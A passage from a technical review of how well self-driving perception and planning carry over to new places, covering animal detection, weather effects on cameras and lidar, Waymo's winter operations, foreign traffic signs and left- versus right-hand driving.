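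The complete warning system did better than its detector because it combined many frames from several cameras. In a 62-day trial, a version from late April caught 194 of 200 recorded cassowary visits and raised 59 false alarms. The true catch rate may be a little lower, because the count relied on sightings first flagged by the detectors and could have missed a bird that never triggered one. Detection is also easier with fixed cameras than with a car's, since the background is the same every day. Even so, a change in the weather in June brought more false alarms.

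Thermal cameras help in the dark. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles* (2025) reports that a thermal camera stayed 88% to 92% accurate in difficult conditions where ordinary cameras fell below 60%. However, its low resolution limits its range, and Saleh and colleagues note that a thermal camera doesn't measure distance. Similar local projects exist for camels in the Middle East and North Africa, described in *Spot-the-Camel* (2023), and for koalas near Brisbane, where Griffith University's *AI technology detects real-time koala crossing in first for field* (2026) reports successful detection from the roadside.

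### Kangaroos and driver assistance since 2017

Kangaroo collisions remain common. In *Mahindra's ADAS can detect cattle, could it work for kangaroos in Australia?*, Megan C (2026) reports that one insurer received more than 15,000 animal-collision claims in 2025, 84% of them involving kangaroos. The article also describes the nearest thing to a commercial precedent, a system in cars from the Indian carmaker Mahindra that uses five radars and a camera to detect cattle, warn the driver and sometimes brake. It reportedly took about three years to develop, even though cattle are large, slow and easy to find on Indian roads. The system is designed for cows at least 100 centimetres tall and 50 wide, and a crouching kangaroo or a wallaby could easily be smaller. A Mahindra engineer sees no fundamental obstacle to a kangaroo version, but the company hasn't announced one.

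Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the most advanced driver assistance that private owners can use in Australia, though the driver must stay alert and remains in charge. *Tesla rolls out Full Self-Driving in Australia* (Gardner, 2025) reported that Australia and New Zealand would be the first right-hand-drive countries to get it. The evidence on how Tesla's cars handle kangaroos is anecdotal and predates that launch. *Can Tesla Autopilot Detect a Hopping Kangaroo?* (CleanTechnica, 2021) describes two owners' videos. In one, the car stops for a small kangaroo that has paused in the road, and in the other, the car hits a kangaroo.

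*We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) provides a much longer record. Zheng, an engineering professor at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues used Tesla's Full Self-Driving every day on Queensland roads and logged more than 500 safety-critical events. They never completed a trip without intervening. Zheng doesn't list kangaroos among the recurring problems, but this is weak evidence that Tesla has solved the problem, because he doesn't say how often the team drove on country roads at dawn or dusk, when kangaroos are most active. He does say that most of the incidents occurred in everyday situations.

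Driving systems can also fail to avoid familiar animals. The Drive's *Watch Tesla's Full Self-Driving Just Flat Out Fail to See a Deer* describes a 2024 video of a Model 3 hitting a deer at night without braking or swerving. Deer are common on American roads and this one was standing still in the lane, so neither an unfamiliar species nor hopping can explain the collision, though darkness might.

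### Missed objects and wrong labels

Most detectors choose from a fixed list of classes, such as car, truck, pedestrian and cyclist, with "background" for everything else. When an object belongs to none of the classes, the detector can still put a box around it and give it the nearest label, or it can treat it as background and send the planner nothing. The detector may have treated the deer in the 2024 video as background, although a video can't show whether the system failed to detect the deer or detected it and failed to brake.

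A wrong label is usually less dangerous than a miss, because the system has still detected an object, but it can lead to a wrong prediction of how that object will move. Zheng found that Tesla's system mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians. A pedestrian at 5 km/h covers about 3 metres in two seconds, while a scooter at 25 km/h covers about 14. A planner using a prediction based on walking pace could therefore leave a gap that the scooter will have filled by the time the car arrives.

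With a single camera, mislabelling an object can also make the system misjudge its distance. Suppose a detector mistakes a 1.3-metre-wide auto-rickshaw for a car and assumes it is 1.8 metres wide. Judged by apparent width alone, a rickshaw 20 metres away would seem to be about 28 metres away. This error is larger than the size differences among ordinary cars would cause, and it makes the system brake late.

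Standard scores don't reflect this difference in danger. In mAP, a truck labelled as a car counts as both a missed truck and a false detection of a car, so it lowers the score more than a truck the detector missed completely.

### Vehicles missing from the training data

India is the usual example of traffic that European and American datasets don't cover. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, lists rickshaws, roaming cattle and pedestrians carrying sacks of produce among the things such systems must handle there. Pedestrians are a familiar class, but the sacks can give them an unfamiliar outline.

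The India Driving Dataset, from 2018, was an early attempt to fill the gap. It has about 10,000 labelled images from 182 drives, and its 34 classes include auto-rickshaws and animals. Cityscapes has no class for auto-rickshaws, so a model trained on it can't label one correctly, however clear the image, and will score zero on that class. To find out whether the model labelled the rickshaws as cars or overlooked them, researchers have to check what it predicted at the places where the rickshaws were.

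The closest figure to an overall error rate comes from FleetOwner, which reported in 2017 that, according to engineers, recognition software could not identify about 15% of vehicles on Indian roads. The article doesn't name the software or the roads, and "identify" could cover both misses and wrong labels. The figure is nine years old, so it shows that developers saw a serious problem then but gives little indication of how large the problem is now.

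The tests between Boston and Singapore include Southeast Asian streets, but they provide limited evidence about unfamiliar animals and vehicles. *xMUDA* uses a broad vehicle class, so its results don't show whether a model confuses one type of vehicle with another. Singapore's orderly traffic is also a poor test of how a model would handle a street full of rickshaws and cattle.

### Can a detector find an animal from its name?

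Open-vocabulary detectors search for classes that an operator types in, such as "cassowary" or "auto-rickshaw", instead of using a fixed list. They are vision-language models, trained on large numbers of images with text. One part of the model turns a region of the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a word or phrase, and the detector reports a match when the two lists are similar enough.

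Li and colleagues used one of these detectors, OWL-ViT, to label their field images. Given only the bird's name, it reached an mAP of 0.683 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added related phrases, such as "flightless bird" and "black ratite" (ratites are the group that includes ostriches and emus), and kept the best match for each region:

score = max(similarity to "cassowary", similarity to each related phrase).

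This raised the mAP to 0.795. The model needed no extra training on cassowaries. The small detector built from internet photographs had found the bird in only 4.2% of frames. The gap is too large to come from scoring alone, although the two figures measure different things and the small detector had to meet a strict limit on false alarms. A general model can now recognise a rare animal that a conventional detector would need months of local images to learn.

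Choosing the words takes some care. On a public dataset of everyday photographs, adding related names improved results for 17 of 19 classes but made them worse for sheep and cows. The names added for sheep included "llama" and "ibex", which led to false matches. Someone also has to think of the animal in advance, or choose a term broad enough to include it.

So far, these results are better evidence for faster labelling than for safer driving. OWL-ViT ran on a remote server and produced training labels, while a much smaller model handled detection on the road. Li and colleagues also found that OWL-ViT often performed poorly on rare species, so they raised the confidence threshold for accepting its labels. An open-vocabulary detector that works on single images also has no better way than any other camera model to measure the distance to a kangaroo in mid-hop.

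## How much do rain, snow, fog and darkness cost?

Darkness lowers camera detectors' scores more than rain, snow or fog does. Rain can cut a lidar detector's score for pedestrians by more than half. Measured losses from fog and snow range from almost nothing to about half of a detector's score. Much of this spread arises because bad-weather datasets usually come from different cities and sensors than the clear-weather datasets researchers compare them with.

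### What weather does to each sensor

Fog droplets scatter light on its way from an object to the camera, and they also scatter daylight into the lens. Distant objects therefore fade until they match the fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, simulate this with a standard formula, Koschmieder's law:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

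where I is the brightness in the foggy image, J the brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance and β the fog's density. If visibility means the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 150 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast and a car 100 metres away keeps 14%.

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the same fog would reduce the echo from a car to roughly 14% of its clear-air strength at 50 metres and 2% at 100. The fog also returns an echo. If it is stronger than the car's, a sensor that keeps only the strongest echo will report a point in mid-air and miss the car. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset that stores the whole returning signal, shows that ordinary processing discards most echoes from objects in dense fog, although its real recordings were made in artificial fog.

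Snowflakes and the spray from other cars' tyres also produce false lidar points and hide whatever is behind them. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) estimated that falling snow made up an average of 9% of the lidar points in recordings from Michigan, and 28% in the worst frame. Rain also makes surfaces behave more like mirrors, so they reflect much of the pulse away from the sensor, which then receives a weak echo or none.

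Darkness hardly affects lidar, which supplies its own light. In the dark, a camera must either expose for longer, which blurs moving objects, or amplify a weak signal, which adds noise. Oncoming headlights and their reflections on a wet road can also wash out part of the image. Radar waves are much longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog with little loss, but radar gives a coarser picture than lidar or a camera.

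Dirt, water or ice on a sensor's cover blocks or blurs the same part of every frame until something removes it, whereas a falling snowflake is gone by the next frame.

### What winter does to the street

Snow also changes the street itself, a problem that even a perfect sensor would not solve. It buries lane markings and kerbs, so a model that learned to find its lane from painted lines can no longer use them. Drivers may then follow the tyre tracks of earlier cars, which don't always match the lanes underneath. A model that has memorised the street from its training data could also predict a lane where there is now a bank of snow.

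Snowbanks also make roads narrower. Suppose a road is 7 metres wide and ploughs leave a metre of snow on each side. Two passing cars, each 2.1 metres wide, would have a total of 0.8 metres to spare instead of 2.8. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) includes this roadside build-up among the winter conditions that the company's robotaxis must handle. Pedestrians look different in winter because thick coats and hoods hide the outline of their heads and limbs. When snow blocks the pavement, they may walk in the road, where a model trained in a warm city would rarely have seen them.

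Deep snow can also make it harder for a vehicle to locate itself. In *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation*, Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues (2025) drove off-road routes by hand, then tested whether the vehicle could repeat them 4, 44 and 113 days later. The vehicle located itself better by lidar when the software ignored points on the ground, presumably because the snow had changed the ground's height and shape.

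### From dry cities to rainy Kirkland

The best-known test of rain uses two Waymo datasets. The Waymo Open Dataset comes mainly from California and Arizona, and 99.4% of its frames show dry weather. In a smaller dataset from Kirkland, near Seattle, 98% of the frames are rainy. In *SPG*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained a lidar detector, PointPillars, on the mostly dry data and measured its average precision for vehicles.

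| Test scenes | Missing lidar points per frame | Lidar points per vehicle | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and Arizona, nearly all dry | 23,000 | 306 | 56.5 |
| Kirkland, dry | 25,100 | 304 | 56.0 |
| Kirkland, rain | 42,800 | 222 | 34.7 |

The move to Kirkland lowered performance by about half a point and the rain lowered it by another 21, so nearly all of the loss came from the weather. Researchers can rarely separate the effect of weather from that of the city, but here they could.

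However, the dry Kirkland test uses only roughly 400 frames, about 2% of the Kirkland total and as many as two 20-second drives contain. These frames could have been easy because they showed a quiet street. Other measurements make the result more believable. Dry Kirkland vehicles had about as many lidar points at every distance as those in California and Arizona, and vehicle sizes hardly differed between the two datasets.

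In rainy Kirkland, PointPillars' vehicle score fell by a quarter within 30 metres and by nearly three quarters beyond 50 metres. A distant car returns few lidar points even on a dry day, so it can't lose many before it becomes hard to detect. The same may be true of pedestrians. PointPillars and a stronger detector, PV-RCNN, both lost 63% of their pedestrian scores, compared with 39% and 25% of their vehicle scores. Xu and colleagues did not report pedestrian scores for dry Kirkland, so umbrellas, raincoats or the city itself may have contributed.

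No reference model was trained on rainy streets, so the 21-point difference in score is not a transfer gap. Rain removes information, and any detector would probably score lower with fewer lidar points per car. Xu and colleagues randomly deleted 17% of the lidar points during training to match the average number in Kirkland, but this raised the score by only 0.8. It did not help more because real rain leaves irregular holes in the scan rather than thinning it evenly.

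### Camera detectors in four kinds of bad conditions

*ACDC* (2021) became a standard source of real images of fog, night, rain and snow, with about 1,000 images per condition. These images come only from the parts of each drive where the condition was intense, and the dataset also includes recordings of the same scenes in clear daylight.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American dataset, and tested them on ACDC images without adaptation. The scores are mAP for 2D bounding boxes at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table shows the loss relative to clear BDD100K test images.

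| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

The order of the conditions is almost the same for all five detectors, with by far the largest losses at night. But the sizes of the losses depend heavily on a few objects, because mAP gives cars, people, buses and trucks equal weight, and the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars. The losses of YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-weather score, look quite different when separated by class.

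| Condition | Cars | People | Buses | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Rain | 6% | 24% | 52% | 21% |
| Snow | 0% | 10% | 58% | 38% |
| Night | 22% | 35% | 78% | 91% |

If we average only cars and people, the night loss falls from 54% to 27%, and the snow loss from 24% to 4%. Snow is unlikely to hide buses while leaving cars visible, so the buses in ACDC may just look different from American ones. In that case, the detector lost those points because the location changed.

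YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, which Mahin and colleagues' formula counts as a loss of zero. Fog can't make cars easier to see, so this result also points to differences between the datasets. The ACDC images are probably less crowded, with between four and five labelled cars each, compared with eleven in the clear BDD100K test images. Easier scenes would hide some of the accuracy lost to bad weather, so the true losses for cars and people could be larger than the table suggests.

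Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, avoided some of these problems by comparing day and night within BDD100K. They set the confidence threshold of an existing detector, YOLOv8x, so that it missed 20% of objects on clear days. At the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A planner could not brake for all of those, so in practice the objects missed at night stay undetected unless another sensor finds them.

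Fog did some harm in another of their tests, which used DAWN, a collection of about 1,000 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. They set one threshold for all four conditions with a target of 20% misses, and the detector missed 25% in fog. The harm from fog depends on its density and on the scenes, so no single percentage would apply to every foggy city.

Well-calibrated confidence scores don't reveal these misses. In the test by Mahin and colleagues, the mAP of the three YOLO detectors halved at night, but their calibration error stayed at about 2 points or less in every condition.

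### Why heavier snow can appear to help lidar

Surprisingly, five lidar detectors trained on KITTI, which has no snow, all scored higher as snowfall got heavier. Yang and Bos tested them on WADS-3D, a dataset they made by labelling 30,104 cars in recordings from Michigan's snowy Upper Peninsula, and sorted the frames by the amount of falling snow. The same trend, with more ups and downs, appeared in CADC, a Canadian dataset recorded with a different lidar.

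Falling snow was still harmful. When Yang and Bos filtered the snow points out of the Michigan scans, average precision rose by a mean of 6.7%. The upward trend remained after filtering, so something else about the snowiest frames must have made their cars easier to detect. The best predictors of whether a detector found a car were the car's distance and the number of lidar points on it, and cars in the snowiest frames had more points. Once the analysis accounted for these factors, the amount of falling snow had almost no predictive value.

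Yang and Bos suggest that snow on a car makes it larger and turns its shiny surface matt, which reflects more of the lidar pulse back to the sensor. This is plausible, and would be the opposite of rain's effect, but they have not tested it. Alternatively, the heaviest snow may have fallen on streets where the cars happened to be easier to scan. In either case, the result compares only light snow with heavy snow, so it doesn't show that detectors score better in a snowstorm than they would on the same streets in summer.

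### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

Bad weather is hard to record and label, so many researchers add artificial weather to clear recordings. For example, *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) tests its method on artificially corrupted versions of KITTI's 3,769 validation samples, but on only 442 samples of real fog.

Results in simulated fog have been a poor guide to results in real fog. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on 270,000 Waymo images, either clear or with simulated fog. The detectors trained on simulated fog beat the clear-weather detector when tested in simulated fog. But on 1,140 images of real fog from Seeing Through Fog, a dataset recorded in northern Europe, the clear-weather detector did best, with an mAP of 6.5, compared with 6.3 for a detector trained on fog of one density and 5.9 for one trained on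 mixed densities.

The poor scores can't all be due to fog. The clear-weather detector scored 33.5 on clear Waymo images, so it lost about four fifths of its score on the real foggy images, far more than any detector lost in ACDC's fog. The cameras, labels and continent had also changed. A detector trained on about 800 of the real foggy images scored 25.5 on the rest, four times as much as the detectors trained on 270,000 Waymo images, but its training images had the same cameras and streets as the test images, as well as the same fog.

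Simulated fog that looks more realistic to people doesn't necessarily produce better detectors. Volunteers preferred Mohamed and Huang's simulated fog to an older simulation in 93% of 440 comparisons. But after further training on real fog, detectors first trained on the newer simulation scored no better than those first trained on the older one (27.2 against 27.9, a difference within the variation between training runs).

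Simulated snow has a similar weakness. According to Yang and Bos, simulations usually show detection declining steadily as snowfall increases, because they add flakes to the air but leave the cars and the ground bare. Real recordings showed the opposite trend. The size of a simulated loss does not predict the size of the real one, but artificial weather can still help find faults in a detector before winter. A detector that fails in mild simulated fog, for example, deserves attention.

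### Separating the weather from the place

An ideal experiment would have four tests, covering the source and target cities in both clear and bad weather. The Kirkland study had all but the bad-weather test in the source cities. Only 0.5% of the test frames from those cities were wet, so the study couldn't show whether rain in Phoenix would have reduced performance as much. Many other studies compare only clear weather in one place with bad weather in another, so their measured effect of weather includes every other difference between the datasets.

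Snow studies are especially prone to this. Yang and Bos criticise an analysis of the MSP dataset that reported losses of up to 50% for vehicles in heavy snow, because it combined four sets of recordings made with different lidars. A change of lidar can cause a loss about that large without any snow, as the section on car sizes showed. Comparisons between their own datasets have the same problem. The average car box in Michigan is shorter and narrower than the one in KITTI, although American cars are generally larger than German ones, so the labelling rules probably differ.

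Repeating one route in different seasons removes most of these differences. *Boreas* (2022) followed a route in Toronto from November 2020 to November 2021, through snow, rain and sun, with the same car, cameras, lidar and radar. *Are We Ready for Radar to Replace Lidar in All-Weather Mapping* (2022) used seven of these drives to test localisation, which means finding the car's position by matching its current scan to an earlier one. Lidar localisation remained accurate in all the weather tested. This is encouraging for an operator that relies on stored maps, but it is weak evidence about detection. Buildings and poles provide thousands of points for localisation, so losing a third of them may not matter, but the same loss can matter when detecting a distant pedestrian, who returns few points to begin with.

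ACDC's paired scenes come close to the same design for cameras. But its original release had hand-made labels only for the bad-weather images, so researchers could not directly score a model on both halves of a pair. *BTSeg* (2023) labelled the clear images with another model, trained on Cityscapes. These labels are useful for training, but testing against them partly measures agreement with the model that produced them.

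### Waymo's preparation for winter

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, described its winter programme in October 2025. It treats snow as a range of conditions, with snowfall from a light dusting to a whiteout and roads that may be ploughed, marked by tyre tracks, slushy or icy. Its cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, equivalent to less than 0.1% of the more than 100 million driverless miles the company reported at the time. Waymo doesn't say how many of the snowy miles had a person at the wheel.

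Waymo's sixth-generation system combines cameras, lidar and radar, and uses heating and automatic cleaning to keep them clear. Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking force when the tyres lose grip. The company tests for loss of traction on closed courses, where a skid is less dangerous, and uses simulation for rare events such as the snowfall that hit New Orleans in early 2025.

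Waymo also sets rules for when its cars may operate in each city, but it hasn't published the thresholds, such as the snow depth or visibility at which service stops. The description shows that Waymo has tested for many of the right problems, but it doesn't include error rates, so it's unclear how well the cars did.

The rules already affect service in places without snow. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service on 18 November 2026 during heavy rain. Five days later, it stopped service again ahead of forecast storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). San Francisco is one of the cities Waymo knows best, so long experience of a place evidently doesn't remove the need for weather limits. Flooding is a particular concern because several Waymo cars have driven onto submerged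 roads.

### Denver's first driverless winter

Denver is the main public test of whether this preparation works. In July, Metzger (2026), in *No-mo drivers*, reported that driverless rides would begin within weeks, ten months after Waymo arrived in the city, so the company had spent one winter there before it removed the drivers. Quartz reports that the first driverless rides were for employees only, and that the planned Denver vehicles included the Ojai, which runs the sixth-generation system. Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, reported that public rides began on 1 September for selected riders.

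In early December 2026, that first winter has just begun, and there is too little public evidence to judge how the driverless cars handle snow. A low number of crashes by spring would not be enough on its own to show that they handle it well, because if Waymo suspends service during every heavy snowfall, its cars will drive most of their winter miles on cleared roads. More useful figures would be the number of driverless miles on snow-covered streets, the hours of service lost to weather, and how often cars stopped or needed help when it was snowing.

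## Do signs, signals and driving side carry over?

Models recognise the signs of an unfamiliar country fairly well but often fail to identify what a sign or signal requires there. In a test on ten datasets, a standard classifier labelled about nine in ten signs correctly without training on signs from the same region. The evidence on driving side is mixed. Some planners drive on the wrong side of the road in a new country, while one that learned to follow the direction of each lane switched sides with almost no loss of performance.

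### Seeing, knowing and acting

To obey a sign or signal, a driving system has to detect it, interpret it under local rules and act on it. Any one of these steps can fail while the other two work.

A model can fail to recognize even a familiar sign when it is hidden, blurred or too far away. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-1M, a dataset of more than a million sign images in 454 categories. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, correctly identified 92.6% of all the test signs but only 87.7% of those smaller than 30 by 30 pixels.

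A system can see a signal clearly and still fail because it applies another country's rule. A red light looks much the same everywhere, but the rules for turning on red differ. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) reports that drivers may usually turn right on red in the United States and China but generally not in Japan, Singapore or the United Kingdom.

A planner can choose the wrong path even when it has the right information. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, the policy trained in Boston drifted into oncoming traffic in Singapore even though it had a map and the positions of the other cars. A policy trained in Singapore made the opposite mistake in Boston.

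### American and European signs

Most European countries base their signs on the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, which the United States never joined. Some European and US signs are nearly identical, but others differ in both shape and colour.

| Message | United States | Typical Vienna Convention design |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Red octagon | Red octagon |
| Give way | Triangle pointing down, red border | Triangle pointing down, red border |
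| Warning | Yellow diamond | Triangle pointing up, red border |
| Speed limit | White rectangle with the words "speed limit" | Number in a red-bordered circle |
| No overtaking | Words on a white rectangle or yellow pennant | Two cars in a red-bordered circle |

Sign details also vary by country. Warning triangles, for example, are white in Germany and yellow in Poland. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) notes that a person who knows only Austrian signs will understand a German one immediately, but that a neural network may not.

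Zhao and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. For each of nine countries, they removed the country's dataset and all other training images from the same region, trained the models on the rest and tested them on the country's signs. For a tenth dataset, which was worldwide, they removed only the dataset itself. The table gives the percentage of signs named correctly by ResNet50 and by CLIP, a vision-language model that they fine-tuned on signs.

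| Test signs from | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| Germany | 94.9 | 94.3 |
| Russia | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| China | 92.6 | 95.0 |
| Iran | 91.4 | 94.5 |
| United States | 90.7 | 95.5 |
| Turkey | 90.2 | 97.7 |
| Slovenia | 85.0 | 94.4 |
| Poland | 84.6 | 97.2 |
| Worldwide | 85.0 | 90.6 |

On average, ResNet50 scored 89.0% and CLIP 93.5%, compared with 92.6% and 95.3% on the main test, where they had trained on all regions. The test images differ, so the declines of 3.6 and 1.8 points are only rough estimates of the transfer gap. Whether a country follows the Vienna Convention doesn't predict how hard its signs are to recognise. ResNet50 did worse on Polish and Slovenian signs than on American ones, although many other European signs remained available for training. CLIP did well on the Polish signs, so they can't be inherently hard to recognise.

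These scores probably overstate how well a car would do. The models received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene. The test also presumably contains few signs from categories that exist only in the excluded country, since those categories would have no training images. Rare signs are also harder to identify. Even with all regions in the training data, ResNet50 correctly named only 83.8% of signs in categories with fewer than 40 test images.

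Models trained on general captioned photographs still need training on traffic signs to recognize them reliably. Without fine-tuning, CLIP, one such model, named only 6.6% of the TS-1M test signs correctly, and adding descriptions of each sign's setting and rule raised this to just 9.7%.

### Does the model know the local rule?

Ma and colleagues asked vision-language models 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in six countries. The questions never named the country, so the models had to work it out from clues such as number plates and lettering. Most models did very well on perception questions about scenes in the United States and very badly on those about scenes in Japan.

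| Model | United States | Japan | Japan, with the local rule supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.0% | 16.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.4% | 15.6% | 94.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.4% | 17.6% | 95.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 71.1% | 46.9% | 91.3% |

Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, a shape that means "give way" in most other countries. If the questions have four options, three of the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. They may have recognised the shape and taken it to mean "give way".

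Ma and colleagues conclude that the models usually detected the sign but lacked the local rule. In a hand-sorted sample of errors, they attributed 84% of InternVL3-8B's errors in Japan and 77% in India to a missing local rule. In one example, the model correctly identified Japan, the United Kingdom, India and China from the scenery but predicted yellow diamond school warning signs in all four, which is correct only in Japan.

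The large gains from supplying the rule are weaker evidence, because the rule can give away the answer. When Ma and colleagues removed the images, supplying the rule still raised InternVL3-8B's overall score from 48.5% to 65.5%, almost the same gain as with the images (61.0% to 77.2%). The models also tended to follow whatever rule they received, and their scores fell when it didn't match the scene. A car that crossed a border with the wrong rules loaded might therefore follow them without detecting the error.

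A model can misread a sign and still plan correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 77.5% of the planning questions about Japan correctly, probably because slowing down or giving way is often right whatever the sign says. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a give-way sign will usually still slow down, so the error shows only when the car should have come to a complete halt.

Seeing the signal correctly is still a separate problem. Ma and colleagues used a much larger model to write the questions and then discarded the faulty ones. The most common fault, at 42%, was misjudging the state of a traffic light or other signal.

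*How do you teach a robotaxi London?* (Koopman) quotes Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, as saying that sirens differ slightly between cities and that solid and flashing lights can have different meanings. For instance, flashing red lights on an American school bus mean that other traffic must stop, and some robotaxis have broken this rule.

### Speed limits on European roads

Europe has been running a large field test of sign reading since July 2024, when the European Union began requiring intelligent speed assistance in every new car. The system combines camera images with map and location data to show the driver the current limit. The European Commission (2021) set out the system's technical rules, including a catalogue of speed-limit signs for each country.

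Many speed limits have no sign, so a car can't determine every limit by reading signs. In an accident study by VUFO (2018), a German research institute, 44% of the speed limits depended only on the type of location, such as a town or motorway. A street with regular street lighting and no speed limit signs normally has a limit of 20 mph in Wales and 30 mph in England, so a car crossing the border has to detect which country it is in.

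Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found that speed limit assist systems made frequent errors on British roads in 2026. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that an MG ZS handled 74.3% of limit changes correctly. The best car, a BMW i5, showed the right limit for 98.39% of the distance but got only 90.3% of the changes right.

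Both BMW figures can be true because most driving takes place between speed limit changes. Suppose a car passes 50 changes in 100 kilometres and gets five wrong, each for 300 metres. It is wrong for 1.5 kilometres, so it scores 98.5% by distance and 90% by change. European approval uses the distance measure, which Autonomous Vehicle International reports can leave gaps in how regulators measure performance. Errors may matter most just after a change, when the driver needs to adjust speed.

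All the cars also displayed speed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. The camera may have misread a sign, or correctly read one that didn't apply to the road, such as a sign in a private car park. In either case, a system that checked each reading against the legal UK limits could have rejected it.

Thatcham's test doesn't show whether these systems do worse abroad. There seem to be no public error rates by country, though carmakers may have them. The European Road Safety Charter describes equipment from the company IVEX that has recorded hundreds of hours of driving for such tests in several countries, but it gives no results.

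### What reverses when traffic changes sides

Flipping training images left to right is an easy way to imitate traffic on the other side of the road. It puts road users in the correct positions but also reverses things that don't depend on the driving side.

| Feature | Right-hand traffic | Left-hand traffic | Correct in a mirrored image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming traffic | Passes on the left | Passes on the right | Yes |
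| Turn across oncoming traffic | Left | Right | Yes |
| Roundabouts | Anticlockwise | Clockwise | Yes |
| Cyclists and buses at the kerb | Usually on the right | Usually on the left | Yes |
| Lettering and numbers | Normal | Normal | No, backwards |
| "No left turn" sign | Arrow points left | Arrow points left | No, becomes "no right turn" |

Some of the errors introduced by mirroring are easy to fix. A developer can relabel the mirrored turn sign as "no right turn" and paste readable text over the reversed lettering. But mirroring can't turn a yellow diamond sign into a red triangle, narrow the lanes or train the model on a different rule about red lights.

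*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* mirrors maps, which have no lettering to reverse, and shows how much of the transfer gap remains. Its policies learned to imitate human drivers in Boston or Singapore. The scores are the percentage of simulated cars that completed their drives successfully.

| Tested in | Trained in the other city | Same policy, mirrored map | Trained locally |
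|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 42.3% | 44.0% | 55.5% |
| Boston | 36.7% | 38.2% | 55.8% |

Mirroring closed only 13% of the gap in Singapore and 8% in Boston. Further training on the target city's map helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps to the same side, as between Boston and Singapore. Most of the gap between cities must come from differences other than driving side, such as lane widths, junction layouts and traffic density.

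*TerraZero* (2026) shows that a policy can adapt to the other side of the road without mirroring. Its simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves and earning rewards for progress along the road, rather than imitating human drivers. A policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore.

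The training method may explain the different results. A policy trained to copy Boston drivers can learn to always keep right, while one rewarded for following its lane is less likely to. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, the improvements from fine-tuning a planner on recorded drives carried over almost fully between American cities but only partly to Singapore. *TerraZero*'s policies also receive a map of the lanes. A real car without a stored map would have to work out each lane's direction from markings and traffic, so a perception error could still put it on the wrong side of the road.

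### Mirrored camera images on Australian highways

In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tested mirroring on camera images. They trained two networks to predict the steering angle from images of American roads and tested them on highways in Queensland. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

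| Training images | PilotNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| American | 343.59 | 359.57 |
| Mirrored American | 930.03 | 824.27 |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| Mirrored American, then Australian | 3.51 | 3.88 |

Mirroring alone more than doubled the error. After further training on Australian images, the networks that had started with mirrored images had slightly lower errors than the others, by 16% and 7%. Training on Australian images reduced the error by about 99% with or without mirroring.

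The driving side can't explain most of the original error. An error of 343.59 corresponds to about 19 degrees of steering, and on a highway with gentle bends, a network that always steered straight would probably have done better. The camera and car also changed with the country, and either change could make the predicted angles wrong.

Mehraban and colleagues attribute the harm from mirroring to reversed signs, text and other asymmetric features. Reversed text is an unlikely cause, since the images were only 200 pixels wide and most lettering would have been unreadable. The steering angles are a more likely cause, because a left bend becomes a right bend in a mirrored image and the correct angle must change direction too. They describe flipping the images but don't mention reversing the angles. Networks trained on mirrored images with the original angles would learn to steer the wrong way,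 and these networks' predictions were negatively correlated with the correct angles (−0.47 and −0.55). The experiment is therefore weak evidence against mirroring in which the angles are also reversed.

### From right-hand to left-hand countries

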